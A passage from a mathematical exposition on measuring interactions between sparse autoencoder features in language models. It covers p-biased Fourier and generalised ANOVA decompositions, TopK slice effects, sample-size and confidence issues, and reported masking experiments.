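| A feature with p = 0.0001 that fires only when one with p = 0.001 does | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

Raw counts make the independent pair in the third row look more closely related than the correlated pair in the second. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) warns that features which fire everywhere dominate raw co-activation in the same way. It also separates two causes of co-firing. Features may jointly represent one continuous concept, or they may represent different concepts that tend to appear in the same text.

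The second cause alone can produce large ratios. Suppose two features fire only in text about one topic, which makes up one token in 1,000, and each fires independently on a tenth of those tokens. Each feature then has p = 0.0001 overall, and they fire together 1,000 times as often as they would by chance, as in the second row.

Training the autoencoder can also hide a correlation between concepts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a four-feature autoencoder on artificial data with four concepts. One concept was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the concepts were independent, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. When one of the rarer concepts appeared only alongside the common one, the rarer concept's feature absorbed part of the common concept's direction. The common concept's own feature can then stay off when the rarer concept's feature fires, so the features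 for two concepts that appear together may rarely fire together.

Co-occurrence therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and another dictionary for the same model may give different results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that the least frequent features were the ones that did not reappear. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a critical level of co-occurrence above which its training algorithm no longer recovers every feature.

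### What correlation does to the basis

Take the pair in the second row. When one feature is on, the other is on 10% of the time instead of 0.01%. The inner product of their basis functions, which would be zero under independence, is

E[φ_1φ_2] = (10^−5 − 10^−8) / (p(1−p)) ≈ 0.1.

The pair function φ_1φ_2 changes much more. It is 9,999 when both features are on, which now happens on one token in 100,000. Its square is then about 100 million, so its mean square is about 1,000 instead of 1. Its inner product with φ_1 is about 10 instead of 0, a correlation of 0.32, so a single feature now partly predicts the pair function.

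The earlier logit example, f = 2y_1 + y_2 + 2y_1y_2, shows the effect. Its squared p-biased coefficients add up to 0.0005, but its variance on correlated text is 0.0007. The extra 0.0002 comes mostly from products of different terms that no longer average to zero, so it doesn't belong to any one feature or to the pair.

Ignoring the correlation can also make the estimated coefficients badly wrong. Averaging f·φ_1φ_2 over this text gives 0.5, which is 2,500 times the true p-biased coefficient of 0.0002. If we remove the interaction, leaving f = 2y_1 + y_2, the average is still 0.3, even though the function is additive and the true coefficient is 0.

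Correlation between features complicates averages over ordinary text. It doesn't affect the on/off coefficients, and an experimenter can make features independent by removing them at random, at least among the features that were on.

### A decomposition for dependent inputs

Statisticians call the splitting of a function by sets of inputs the functional ANOVA or Hoeffding decomposition. It writes f as a sum of components f_S, where f_S depends only on the inputs in S. For independent inputs, the components are

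f_S = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} E[f | y_T],

where E[f | y_T] is the average of f given the states of the features in T. For independent switches, f_S is just c_p(S)φ_S.

This formula produces false interactions when the inputs are dependent. For f = y_1 + y_2 with our correlated pair, learning that feature 1 is on raises the expected value of f by 1.1, because feature 2 is then on 10% of the time. The formula assigns 1.1 to each feature and subtracts the excess through a pair component. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the same example with two correlated normal variables.

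The generalised functional ANOVA avoids this by requiring each f_S to have zero inner product with every function of a strict subset of S. A pair component then contains nothing that either feature could predict alone. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to Charles Stone's 1994 work. Giles Hooker later rewrote it as a constrained least-squares problem.

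For inputs with finitely many values, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives explicit components by dividing by probabilities. For two switches, the pair component is a multiple of

h(y_1, y_2) = (−1)^{y_1+y_2} / P(y_1, y_2),

where P is the probability of that on/off pattern. To check the condition, fix y_1 and average over y_2. The probabilities cancel the denominators, leaving one +1 and one −1. If the features are independent, h is proportional to φ_1φ_2, and for fair coins it is proportional to the parity function x_1x_2.

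If b_12 is the on/off coefficient of the pair, matching it to h gives

variance of the pair component = b_12² / Σ 1/P,

where the sum runs over the four patterns. The results for the logit example are:

| Part of the variance | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.0004 (80%) | 0.00048 (68%) |
| Feature 2 | 0.0001 (20%) | 0.00014 (20%) |
| Covariance between the two single components | 0 | 0.00005 (7%) |
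| Pair | 0.00000004 (0.008%) | 0.00003 (4.7%) |

Correlation makes the pair's contribution about 800 times larger, although the function is the same. The single effects also rise, from 2 and 1 to 2.18 and 1.18, because each one now includes the part of the interaction that its feature predicts.

In the topic example, it is simpler to use the ordinary p-biased basis within the topic, where the features are independent with p = 0.1. There, the pair accounts for 5.4% of the variance. This only works if we can identify the topic and the topic explains the whole correlation.

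In the generalised decomposition, components of sets that aren't nested can still be correlated, which is why the table needs a covariance row. With three or more features, the single-feature components may not form the best additive approximation, because the component for features 1 and 2 can be correlated with feature 3. To split the variance by order, one can fit the best additive function, then the best function that also includes pairs, and so on, and record how much each step improves the fit. These improvements add up to the variance, but they don't divide it among individual sets.

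Computing the components is also harder. Each coefficient used to be a separate average, but now we find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations that contains the inner products between components. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) notes that there can be too many components to compute even if one stops at pairs. Each pair also needs an estimate of how often the two features fire together.

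Some kinds of dependence are too strong for the theory. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) assumes that, however we divide the inputs into two groups, each joint pattern is at least a fixed fraction as likely as it would be if the groups were independent. This fails if one feature fires only when another does, because one of the pair's four on/off patterns never occurs. The product of the two features then equals the rarer feature on every token, so any function on such text is additive in the two features, and we can't tell from text alone whether they interact.

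*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) uses weaker conditions, but one of them is still that no group of inputs completely determines another. An autoencoder with exactly 100 active features violates this condition, because the states of all but one feature determine the state of the last.

### Exactly k features on

In a TopK autoencoder, exactly k of the n features are on for each token if at least k strengths are positive. For example, *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses 82,944 features with k = 64. The patterns with exactly k features on form a slice of the cube. To isolate the effect of the constraint, suppose that all these patterns are equally likely, so each feature is on with probability p = k/n.

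The constraint alone makes features slightly negatively correlated. The number of active features is fixed, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of all the features' variances and covariances. By symmetry every pair has the same correlation, so that correlation must be −1/(n−1). For a million features this is about −0.000001. With k = 100, a pair fires together 1% less often than independent features would.

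These tiny correlations matter for functions that depend on many features equally. One example is the earlier function in which every pair has the same on/off coefficient b_2. With independent features, single effects seemed to account for 99.5% of its variance. On the slice there are always 4,950 active pairs, so the function is constant and has no variance.

The on/off polynomial also stops being unique. If feature 1 is on, exactly 99 others are on too, so

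y_1 = (1/99) Σ_{j≠1} y_1y_j

on every pattern in the slice. A single effect and a sum of 999,999 pair terms are the same function there. They differ only off the slice, for example after an experimenter removes an active feature.

To make the expansion unique again, Filmus and Mossel (2015), in *Harmonicity and Invariance on Slices of the Boolean Cube*, use a representation due to Charles Dunkl. Every function on the slice equals exactly one harmonic polynomial of degree at most k, when k is at most n/2. A polynomial is harmonic if adding the same constant to every variable leaves its value unchanged. For example, y_1 − y_2 is harmonic but y_1 is not, and the harmonic version of y_1 is

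y_1 = k/n + (1/n) Σ_j (y_1 − y_j).

Differences are natural here because turning one feature on requires turning another off.

Filmus (2014), in *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube*, builds an orthogonal basis from products of such differences. First we number the features. The basis function for a single feature b then compares it with all the earlier ones:

χ_b = Σ_{a<b} (y_a − y_b).

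So χ_2 = y_1 − y_2 and χ_3 = y_1 + y_2 − 2y_3. No feature comes before feature 1, so there is no χ_1, and there are n − 1 functions of degree 1 instead of n. For a larger set B = {b_1 < … < b_d}, we multiply the differences y_{a_i} − y_{b_i} and sum the products over all choices of distinct features a_i outside B with a_i < b_i. Sets that allow no such choice have no basis function.

Filmus points out that the basis depends on how the features are numbered. A dictionary's numbering is arbitrary, so a coefficient in this basis has no natural meaning as the interaction of a particular set of features. The total weight at each degree does not depend on the numbering, and these weights still add up to the variance. Filmus also defines influence for a pair of features instead of a single feature, as half the mean squared change in f when the two swap states.

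### When the slice and the p-biased cube agree

For small sets of features, we can mostly ignore the constraint. *Invariance principle on the slice* (2015) shows that when we rewrite a product of d features as a harmonic polynomial, the coefficient of that product changes from 1 to (n−2d+1)/(n−d+1). For a pair of features in a dictionary of a million, the new coefficient is 0.999998.

The approximation gets worse as d approaches √k. With k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the mean square of the d-factor product (y_1 − y_2)(y_3 − y_4)… on the slice is 0.99 times its value under the p-biased measure for d = 2, but 0.63 times for d = 10 and 0.13 times for d = 20. The slice value is lower because each further active feature uses up one of the 100 places, and the shortfall grows roughly like d²/2k.

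Filmus and Mossel prove a general version for harmonic polynomials with variance 1 on the slice. Suppose that p(1−p)n is at least 3 ln n and that the degree d is at most K√(p(1−p)n), for some constant K. Then, for any function ψ whose slope is never steeper than 1, the average of ψ(f) on the slice differs from its p-biased average by at most a constant times

√(d / √(p(1−p)n)).

In the running example, p(1−p)n is about 100 and 3 ln n is about 41, so the first condition holds. The second is more restrictive because, in the proof, K is at most about 0.14, which allows only degree 1 when 100 features are active. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to how the error scales than as a guarantee for current dictionaries.

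Two other results from the same paper don't require harmonic polynomials. If a function takes values between −1 and 1 and depends on m features, its averages on the slice and the cube differ by at most a constant times m/(p(1−p)n). For a 0/1 function with total influence I, the difference is at most about 1.25 I/√(p(1−p)n). An OR of 6,931 features at p = 0.0001 is on for 50.0% of inputs under the p-biased measure and 50.1% on the slice.

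Outputs that depend on the number of active features can behave differently in the slice and under the p-biased measure. For example, an output that is on when at least 100 features are active is always on in the slice but on only about half the time under the p-biased measure. Its total influence is about 4, so the bound allows this difference. Harmonic polynomials avoid the problem because they can't represent the number of active features.

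These comparisons assume that every pattern with k active features is equally likely, but in real text some patterns are more likely than others. For small sets, the 1% effect of the constraint is negligible compared with correlations like the one in our example.

### Fixing the number only on average

Many autoencoders, including JumpReLU ones, control only the average number of active features. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so a single token can have more or fewer than k active features. Neither JumpReLU nor BatchTopK restricts the on/off patterns to a slice.

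If all features have the same small firing rate, the variation in the number of active features, N, determines the average correlation between pairs:

average correlation ≈ (Var(N)/L − 1) / (n−1).

Independent features have Var(N) ≈ L, so the average correlation is zero. TopK has Var(N) = 0, which gives −1/(n−1) again. If L were 100 and N had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the average correlation would be 0.000008, but some pairs could still be strongly correlated.

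Filmus's basis functions remain orthogonal when N varies, as long as the distribution treats all features alike. But they no longer cover every function, because they leave out anything that depends on N.

### Whether a feature fires and how strongly

An on/off variable also discards a feature's strength. Let z_i be the strength of feature i, with z_i = 0 when the feature is off. If the features are independent, the functional ANOVA formula works for strengths just as it does for on/off variables. O'Donnell calls the result the orthogonal decomposition, and others call it the Efron–Stein decomposition. It doesn't need an explicit basis, and the weight at each degree and the influence of a feature keep their meaning.

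O'Donnell's example has two inputs, each equally likely to be off, weak or strong. The function is 1 when both are strong and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1/9. When the first input is strong, the average rises to 1/3, so that input's single component is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. When it is off or weak, the average is 0 and the component is −1/9. When both inputs are strong, the pair component is what remains, 1 − 1/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 4/9. The pair component accounts for half of the function's variance.

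For a sparse feature, we can split a single component g(z_i) further into two orthogonal parts. The first is a multiple of φ_i and depends only on whether the feature fires. The second is zero when the feature is off and averages to zero over the tokens where it is on, so it depends only on how strongly the feature fires.

Suppose a feature adds its strength z_i to a logit, and this strength has mean μ and standard deviation τ when the feature is active. For small p, the variance is about pμ² from firing plus pτ² from strength. If active strengths follow an exponential distribution, then τ = μ and the on/off variable captures only half of the variance. For a product z_1z_2 of two independent features, the on/off variables capture a quarter of the variance, and for a product of three, an eighth. The fraction lost grows with the order of the interaction, no matter how rare the features are.

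Thresholding sometimes removes an interaction completely. Clarke and colleagues found one Gemma feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that fire together on phrases with intermediate meanings. The text tends to mean "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Both features are on in either case, so their thresholded values can't distinguish the two meanings.

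An analysis that records only whether each feature is on or off can miss effects that depend on strength. For example, let f be +1 when both features are on and "all of" is stronger, −1 when both are on and "some of" is stronger, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the features are independent and their strengths have the same distribution. The average of f is then zero for every on/off pattern, so an on/off analysis finds no effect of any order. Yet almost all of the variance of f comes from the interaction between the two features. About a third comes from the strength of "some of" combined with whether "all of" fires, another third from the strength of "all of" combined with whether "some of" fires, and the rest from the two strengths jointly.

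Thresholding can also create an interaction. In a cluster of Gemma features for the possessive apostrophe, Clarke and colleagues saw one feature weaken roughly linearly as another strengthened, along a continuum from named people to generic ones. Suppose two such features each have strength 2 when only one fires and strength 1 when both fire, and the logit is the sum of their strengths, z_1 + z_2. The logit is then 2 whether one feature is on or both are. As a function of which features are on, it is twice an OR, with an interaction of −2, even though it is exactly additive in the strengths.

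Using three levels (inactive, weak and strong) instead of two recovers much of the lost information. With exponential strengths, we can call an active feature strong if it exceeds about 1.6 times its mean strength and weak otherwise. We then capture 82% of the variance instead of 50% for a single linear effect, and 68% instead of 25% for the product of two features. The decomposition for categorical inputs also covers correlated three-level features, but we then need to know the probabilities of nine patterns for each pair instead of four.

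## Estimating an interaction from text or by switching features

So far we have treated f as known. In practice, we have to estimate its coefficients from a limited number of model runs. We can run the model on ordinary text and record which features fire, or we can switch features on and off and see how the output changes. For rare features, switching takes many orders of magnitude fewer runs, but it measures a slightly different quantity.

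### How much text a coefficient needs

The coefficient c_p(S) is the expected value of f φ_S, so we can estimate it by averaging f φ_S over N tokens. If f stays between −1 and 1 and features fire independently, the variance of f φ_S on one token is at most E_p[φ_S²] = 1, so the standard error is at most 1/√N for any p.

Unfortunately, the coefficient itself shrinks as p falls. If S has on/off coefficient m and larger sets change it little, c_p(S) is about m p^{|S|/2}. To bring the standard error down to that size, we need about

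N = 1 / (m² p^{|S|})

tokens. Since N p^{|S|} is the expected number of tokens on which every feature in S fires, this means waiting for about 1/m² of those tokens. An interaction of m = 0.1 takes about 100 of them.

The table gives the numbers for p = 0.0001. Its last column is for the switching method, described later, which keeps each feature at random half the time.

| Size of S | Times all of S fires in 10^9 tokens | Tokens of text needed | Masked runs needed |
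|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10^4/m² | 4/m² |
| 2 | 10 | 10^8/m² | 16/m² |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10^12/m² | 64/m² |

With a billion tokens, the coefficient of a given triple exceeds the standard error only if the third-order difference m is above about 32. For a function between −1 and 1, m is at most 8, so a billion tokens are too few to estimate the interaction of any three independent features, however strong it is.

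We can reduce the noise by subtracting the fitted single effects from f before estimating the pair coefficients. This leaves the pair coefficients unchanged because φ_S is orthogonal to the single effects. If the subtraction cuts the typical size of the output on the relevant tokens from 1 to 0.1, we need 100 times fewer tokens. But if two features never fire together in the text, we can't estimate their joint effect without assuming something about the function.

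Correlated features are easier in this respect. The earlier pair, which fires together 1,000 times more often than chance, would do so about 10,000 times in a billion tokens. But these tokens may be unusual in other ways. If a third feature usually accompanies the pair and raises the logit by itself, the first two will appear to interact in the text even when the function is additive.

### Why the usual confidence intervals fail

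As we saw with hypercontractivity, φ_i has a fourth moment of about 1/p, which is 10,000 in the running example, compared with 3 for a normal variable with the same variance. For a pair, it is about 100 million. A few very large values therefore determine both the estimate and its apparent precision.

Suppose f is the AND of two features and we have ten million tokens. The true pair coefficient is about 0.0001. In about 90% of samples this size, the two features never fire together, so f is zero on every token. The estimate and the sample standard deviation are then both zero, so the "95% confidence interval" has zero width and misses the true value. Estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data (bootstrapping) doesn't help, because resampling can't produce an event that the sample lacks. If the features fire together once, the estimate is about 0.001, ten times too large.

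With a billion tokens, the features fire together about ten times, and the usual interval contains the true value in about 93% of samples. The interval lies entirely below the true value in 6.7% of samples and entirely above it in 0.7%. The number of joint firings is therefore worth reporting with any estimate from text.

Hoeffding's inequality gives confidence intervals without the normal approximation. Jin and colleagues use it to estimate how often adding random features to an explanation leaves the prediction unchanged. Each trial gives a 0 or a 1, so ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is about 740 trials, regardless of the number of features.

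Hoeffding's inequality is much less useful for a pair coefficient estimated from text, because it depends on the range of possible values and one token can contribute as much as 1/p to the sum. It then requires on the order of 1/(m²p⁴) tokens, or 10^16/m² when p = 10^-4. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which reduces this to the order of 10^8/m².

A sample with no events can still put an upper limit on their rate. Jin and colleagues give another bound, by which about 300 random trials that all leave the prediction unchanged are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such trials would change it. By the same calculation, it takes about 300 million tokens without an occurrence to show that something happens on fewer than one token in 100 million.

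### Switching features directly

To remove a feature from a token, an experimenter subtracts its strength times its direction from the activation vector and runs the rest of the model. To add a feature, the experimenter adds a multiple of its direction instead. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping every feature gives exactly the original activation. If the experimenter rebuilt the vector from the kept features alone, the autoencoder's errors would also affect the result.

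If the experimenter keeps each feature with probability q, the factor p^{|S|} in the sample-size formula becomes [q(1−q)]^{|S|}. The original formula omits 1−p because it is close to 1 for rare features. At q = 1/2, estimating the interaction for a set S takes about 4^{|S|}/m² runs, and the same runs can be used to estimate every pairwise interaction among the masked features.

Switching the features on and off is a more direct way to estimate the interaction of a single pair. Each token on which feature 1 fires (about 100,000 in a billion tokens) can be run in four versions, one for each combination of the two features on and off. The difference f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) removes the separate effects of all the other features, since they are the same in all four runs. If this difference averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tokens, then 100 tokens, or 400 runs, give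 a standard error of 0.03. Estimating the interaction from text could take ten billion tokens to reach a standard error of 0.1.

The disadvantage of switching features is that text may never produce the resulting combinations. If two features never occur in the same context, their interaction may not affect what the model ordinarily does. The experimenter must also choose a strength for each feature that text did not activate, and the measured interaction depends on that choice.

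Even when an experimenter only removes features, the measured interaction depends on how much of each feature is removed. When *Behavioral Compositionality* removed half of each feature's contribution instead of all of it, the share of variance that single effects failed to explain fell in eight of nine settings. This would be expected of a smooth function, which is close to linear over small enough changes. Part of the interaction measured under complete removal therefore comes from moving the model far from its original state.

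### The chosen rate changes the share of variance

The keep rate q also affects how important interactions appear to be. Take

f = y_1 + y_2 + y_1y_2,

where having both features on adds 1 beyond their separate effects. On average, switching on one feature raises f by 1 + q. The single effects therefore contribute 2q(1−q)(1+q)² to the variance and the pair contributes q²(1−q)², so the pair's share is

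q(1−q) / [2(1+q)² + q(1−q)].

| Rate q | Average effect of each feature | Interaction | Pair's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.75 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 1 | 0.005% |

The share peaks at 5.9% when q is 1/3. A report that interactions explain 5% of the variance is therefore hard to interpret without the keep rate.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) warn in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that an arbitrary function can behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. They expect little change when the inputs are training examples, as in their work, because a network trained on 20% more data is usually much the same. For features, one can check whether the results depend on p by repeating the experiment at a second value. *Behavioral Compositionality* did this at p = 0.75,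 and adding pairs still improved the predicted ranking of feature combinations in all nine settings tested.

### How many masks a pairwise fit needs

With 16 features there are 65,536 possible masks. *Behavioral Compositionality* sampled 384 masks per prompt, fitted its approximations on 256 and tested them on the other 128. The additive approximation has 17 coefficients and the pairwise one has 137.

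The error on the test masks combines the interaction that the approximation can't represent with error in the fitted coefficients. Fitting on too few masks can therefore make pairs look useless when they aren't. With 160 masks for fitting, adding pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of 18 settings, but with 224 or 256 it did so in all 18.

The unexplained variance was estimated less precisely than the ranking. Across five fresh sets of 384 masks for the same prompts, the standard deviation was typically 14% of the mean for the share of variance left after single effects and 18% for the share left after pairs. For the ranking scores, it was below 0.4%. These experiments can therefore show that pairs help, but they give only a rough estimate of how much interaction remains beyond pairs.

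A token with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs, so a pairwise fit has 5,051 coefficients. Ordinary least squares needs at least that many masks for each token. If we only want the total amount of interaction, we can avoid fitting these coefficients.

### Measuring total interaction without a list

Saunshi and colleagues devised a test of this kind for the effects of training data. Their on/off variables record which examples are in the training set, and f is a trained network's score on one test example. Evaluating f once requires training at least one network, and an earlier project had trained around a million networks to fit additive approximations. Saunshi and colleagues wanted to find out how good the best additive approximation is without fitting it.

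The test compares the outputs for two related inputs. Draw y from the p-biased measure, then apply the noise described earlier to get y′, redrawing each feature with probability 1−ρ. An active feature turns off with probability (1−ρ)(1−p), and an inactive one turns on with probability (1−ρ)p. The noise stability is the average of f(y)f(y′), which equals

Σ_d ρ^d W_d,

where W_d is the weight at degree d. The outputs therefore agree less when more of the weight is at high degree.

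Now subtract the mean from f, so that W_0 = 0. Let h be the noise stability of the result, V its variance and B its weight at degree 2 and above. The weight at degree 1 is V − B, and everything in B shrinks by a factor of at most ρ². Hence

h ≤ ρ(V − B) + ρ²B,

and rearranging gives

B/V ≤ (ρ − h/V) / (ρ − ρ²).

The terms in B contribute a nonnegative amount to h, so h ≥ ρ(V − B), which also gives a lower bound, B/V ≥ 1 − h/(ρV). For example, if ρ = 0.5 and h/V = 0.45, interactions account for between 10% and 20% of the variance.

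The upper bound is always 1/(1−ρ) times the lower one, so a small ρ gives a narrower range. A small ρ also requires more data, because an error of 0.01 in h/V moves the lower bound by 10 percentage points at ρ = 0.1, compared with 2 at ρ = 0.5.

### Why the mean has to come out

Saunshi and colleagues leave the mean in. Their bound is

B/E_p[f²] ≤ (1 − h′) / (1 − ρ²),

where h′ is the noise stability of the original f divided by E_p[f²]. This is correct, but it counts a constant as part of the additive approximation. With rare features, the constant can be nearly all of f.

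Take f = 1 − y_1y_2, which is 1 unless both features are on. At p = 0.0001, 99.98% of its variance comes from the interaction between them. With ρ = 1/2, the original bound limits interactions to at most about 10^−8 of E_p[f²], which makes the function look almost perfectly additive. Subtracting the mean first gives an upper bound on B/V of 99.98%, which matches the true share.

In practice, we don't have to estimate the mean separately, because it cancels in

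h = V − ½ E_p[(f(y) − f(y′))²].

The mean may matter in Saunshi and colleagues' experiments too, although they used p = 1/2. They trained image classifiers on random halves of 10,000 pictures and estimated B/E_p[f²] for 1,000 test images. The ratio was below 0.1 for almost half of the images, and the additive fit looked best where the networks were confidently right or wrong. But the mean score for such an image is far from zero, which makes E_p[f²] large, so the ratio could be small even if interactions accounted for much of the variance.

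### A sharper estimate and its successor

Saunshi and colleagues also give a more precise method. The noise stability is a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the weights W_d. They estimate it at 0, ρ and 2ρ, fit a quadratic, and take W_0 and W_1 from its constant and linear coefficients. Subtracting these from E_p[f²] gives B. If the output is bounded, estimation with an error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations, regardless of the number of inputs.

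That error is absolute, which is a problem for rare outputs. An output that is on for one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, so measuring B to within a tenth of the variance means setting ε = 0.00001. The theorem then requires about 10^15 evaluations, up to a constant. A logit that varies substantially from token to token doesn't have this problem.

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, use the test to check additive scores that someone else has computed. The checker has to compare the prediction error with B, because an error of 0.22 may be the best that any additive approximation can achieve, or the supplier may have halved all the scores when the best possible error was 0.022.

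The checker reduces its own computation, though not the total, by asking the supplier to do the 1/ε³ evaluations and secretly repeating about 1/ε² of them. If the supplier falsified many results, the checker will probably notice. If the supplier falsified only a few, the estimate of B is still accurate.

Karchmer and colleagues point out that the method also works for switching a model's internal components. Each evaluation then requires running the model once instead of training it again, so the test should take far less compute for features than for training data.

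### What redrawing does to a real token

Applying the test to features is awkward because redrawing also switches features on. With ρ = 0.9, a token with 100 active features loses about 10 of them and gains about 10 others from anywhere in the dictionary. A token in a recipe might gain features for tax law and chest X-rays. The experimenter also has to choose a strength for each new feature.

The formula for noise stability assumes that y comes from the p-biased measure as well. A real token doesn't, since its features are correlated. If we start from real tokens and redraw features independently, y and y′ have different distributions and the bounds no longer follow. We also can't expect to find suitable pairs in unedited text, because two tokens would share only 0.01 active features on average if features fired independently.

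A better option is to stay within one token and treat its 100 active features as the inputs. The experimenter draws a random mask that keeps each feature with probability q, then makes a second mask by redrawing each keep-or-remove decision with probability 1−ρ. Within each mask, features are kept independently with probability q, so the bounds hold exactly, and the experimenter never has to add a feature.

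The result applies only to that token and keep rate, and it also depends on the number of masked features. In the earlier comparison with 16 masked features, pairs matched single effects when interactions were about 73% as strong as single effects. Masking all 100 active features at q = 1/2 lowers this threshold to 28%, closer to the 14% for text.

### How biased inputs expose a parity

It would also help to know which features matter before measuring their interactions. Learning theorists have studied this problem for parities of k unknown inputs.

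Under the uniform measure, a parity of k inputs has all its Fourier weight at degree k, so a learner who has found k−1 of the inputs gets no sign of being close. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that estimating low-degree coefficients therefore does not help.

The situation changes when p is not 1/2. For a parity with outputs of −1 and +1, each of the k relevant inputs has a first-order coefficient of size

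2√(p(1−p)) |1−2p|^{k−1},

and every other input has a coefficient of zero. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that one can then find the parity by correlating the output with one input at a time. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes the bias as turning a single product into a "staircase" of terms of lower degree.

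A network can find which input bits matter without learning the function on all inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel trained ordinary networks on biased inputs and found that they still made errors on uniform ones, since the training data contained almost no inputs with about half the bits on. They therefore train on biased inputs first and then on uniform ones. They prove that, for even k, a two-layer network can learn any parity of k bits this way in a number of steps polynomial in the number of input bits, with an exponent that does not depend on k. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves a similar benefit when the data already contain some sparse inputs and the network trains on those first.

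Cornacchia and Mossel also describe functions for which this approach fails. These functions compute one parity when few inputs are on and a different parity when many are on, so samples at a single low rate contain almost no information about the second parity. The approach could fail in the same way if a researcher used heavily masked tokens to predict a model's behavior on unmasked ones.

### Why the trick works less well for rare features

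The first-order coefficients of a parity of k inputs are largest when p is about 1/(4k). As p goes to 0, they fall like 2√p. For ten inputs, the coefficient is 0.20 at p = 0.026 but only 0.02 at p = 0.0001, so estimating it at the smaller p takes about 100 times as many samples. The coefficients also become less informative, because at most one of the ten features is usually on, and an additive function would have almost the same first-order coefficients as the parity.

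When features are rarely active, the first-order coefficients of an AND of two features are much smaller than its pair coefficient. The first-order coefficients are about p^{3/2}, or 10^−6 in the running example, while the pair coefficient is about 10^−4. At p = 1/2, all three coefficients are 1/4. Looking for single-feature correlations in text may therefore miss features that act only in combination, which matters a great deal when looking for a rare trigger.

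Using the same rate for every input can also hide an input's effect. In the function y_1(y_2 − y_3), the average effect of feature 1 is p_2 − p_3, which is zero whenever features 2 and 3 have equal rates. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) proves that at most k−1 common rates can make all the first-order coefficients of a function of k inputs zero, but that doesn't guarantee that every relevant input has a nonzero coefficient at the other rates.

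Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, solve this by choosing a separate random rate for each input. They prove that for any function of a few inputs, all the relevant first-order coefficients are then very likely to be large enough to detect. A two-layer network can learn the function from roughly n² samples, where n is the total number of inputs. The rates must be random because, for any fixed set of rates, the first-order coefficients of the corresponding basis function φ_S are all zero.

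The theorem covers rates between 12.5% and 87.5% at most, so it doesn't apply to the natural firing rates of sparse features. If features 2 and 3 fire with probabilities 0.00005 and 0.00015, the average effect of feature 1 has magnitude 0.0001, and its coefficient at p_1 = 0.0001 is about 10^−6. But an experimenter who masks the active features of a token can choose a different keep rate for each feature within the theorem's range.

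## What has been measured on sparse autoencoder features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala report the most direct measurements of interaction between sparse autoencoder features. For each prompt, they apply the random masks described earlier (256 for fitting and 128 for testing) to the 16 strongest active features at one layer and one token. They measure a single number as the output, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

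Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the Fourier weight above degree r:

R_r = Σ_{|S|>r} c_q(S)² / Σ_{|S|≥1} c_q(S)².

Here q is the probability of keeping a feature, which is 1/2 in the main experiments, and c_q(S) is the p-biased Fourier coefficient at p = q. R_1 is the share of the variance that single effects leave unexplained, and R_2 is the share still unexplained after adding pair effects. Both depend on q.

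### Small residuals in later layers

The main comparison covers three models and six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts for each combination. It uses a layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the median R_1.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
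| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Judging which number is greater | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

In every setting, single effects explain more than 90% of the variance for the median prompt.

To test whether this is specific to the learned features, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same sum. The masked activation vectors also keep the same mean and covariance, so the masks move the activation equally far on average. The learned features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. The gap was largest for pronouns in Mistral (2.4% against 14.1%) and was almost zero for comparing numbers in the same model (6.5% against 6.6%).

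The gap could arise because the autoencoder has found directions that the model processes as separate units, or because the features differ in strength. Any function of a single switch is additive, however nonlinear the model is, so if one of the 16 features is much stronger than the rest, the residual will be small. Random mixing spreads that feature over all 16 switches, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interaction. Comparing the features with mixtures that preserve the individual sizes would help separate the two explanations.

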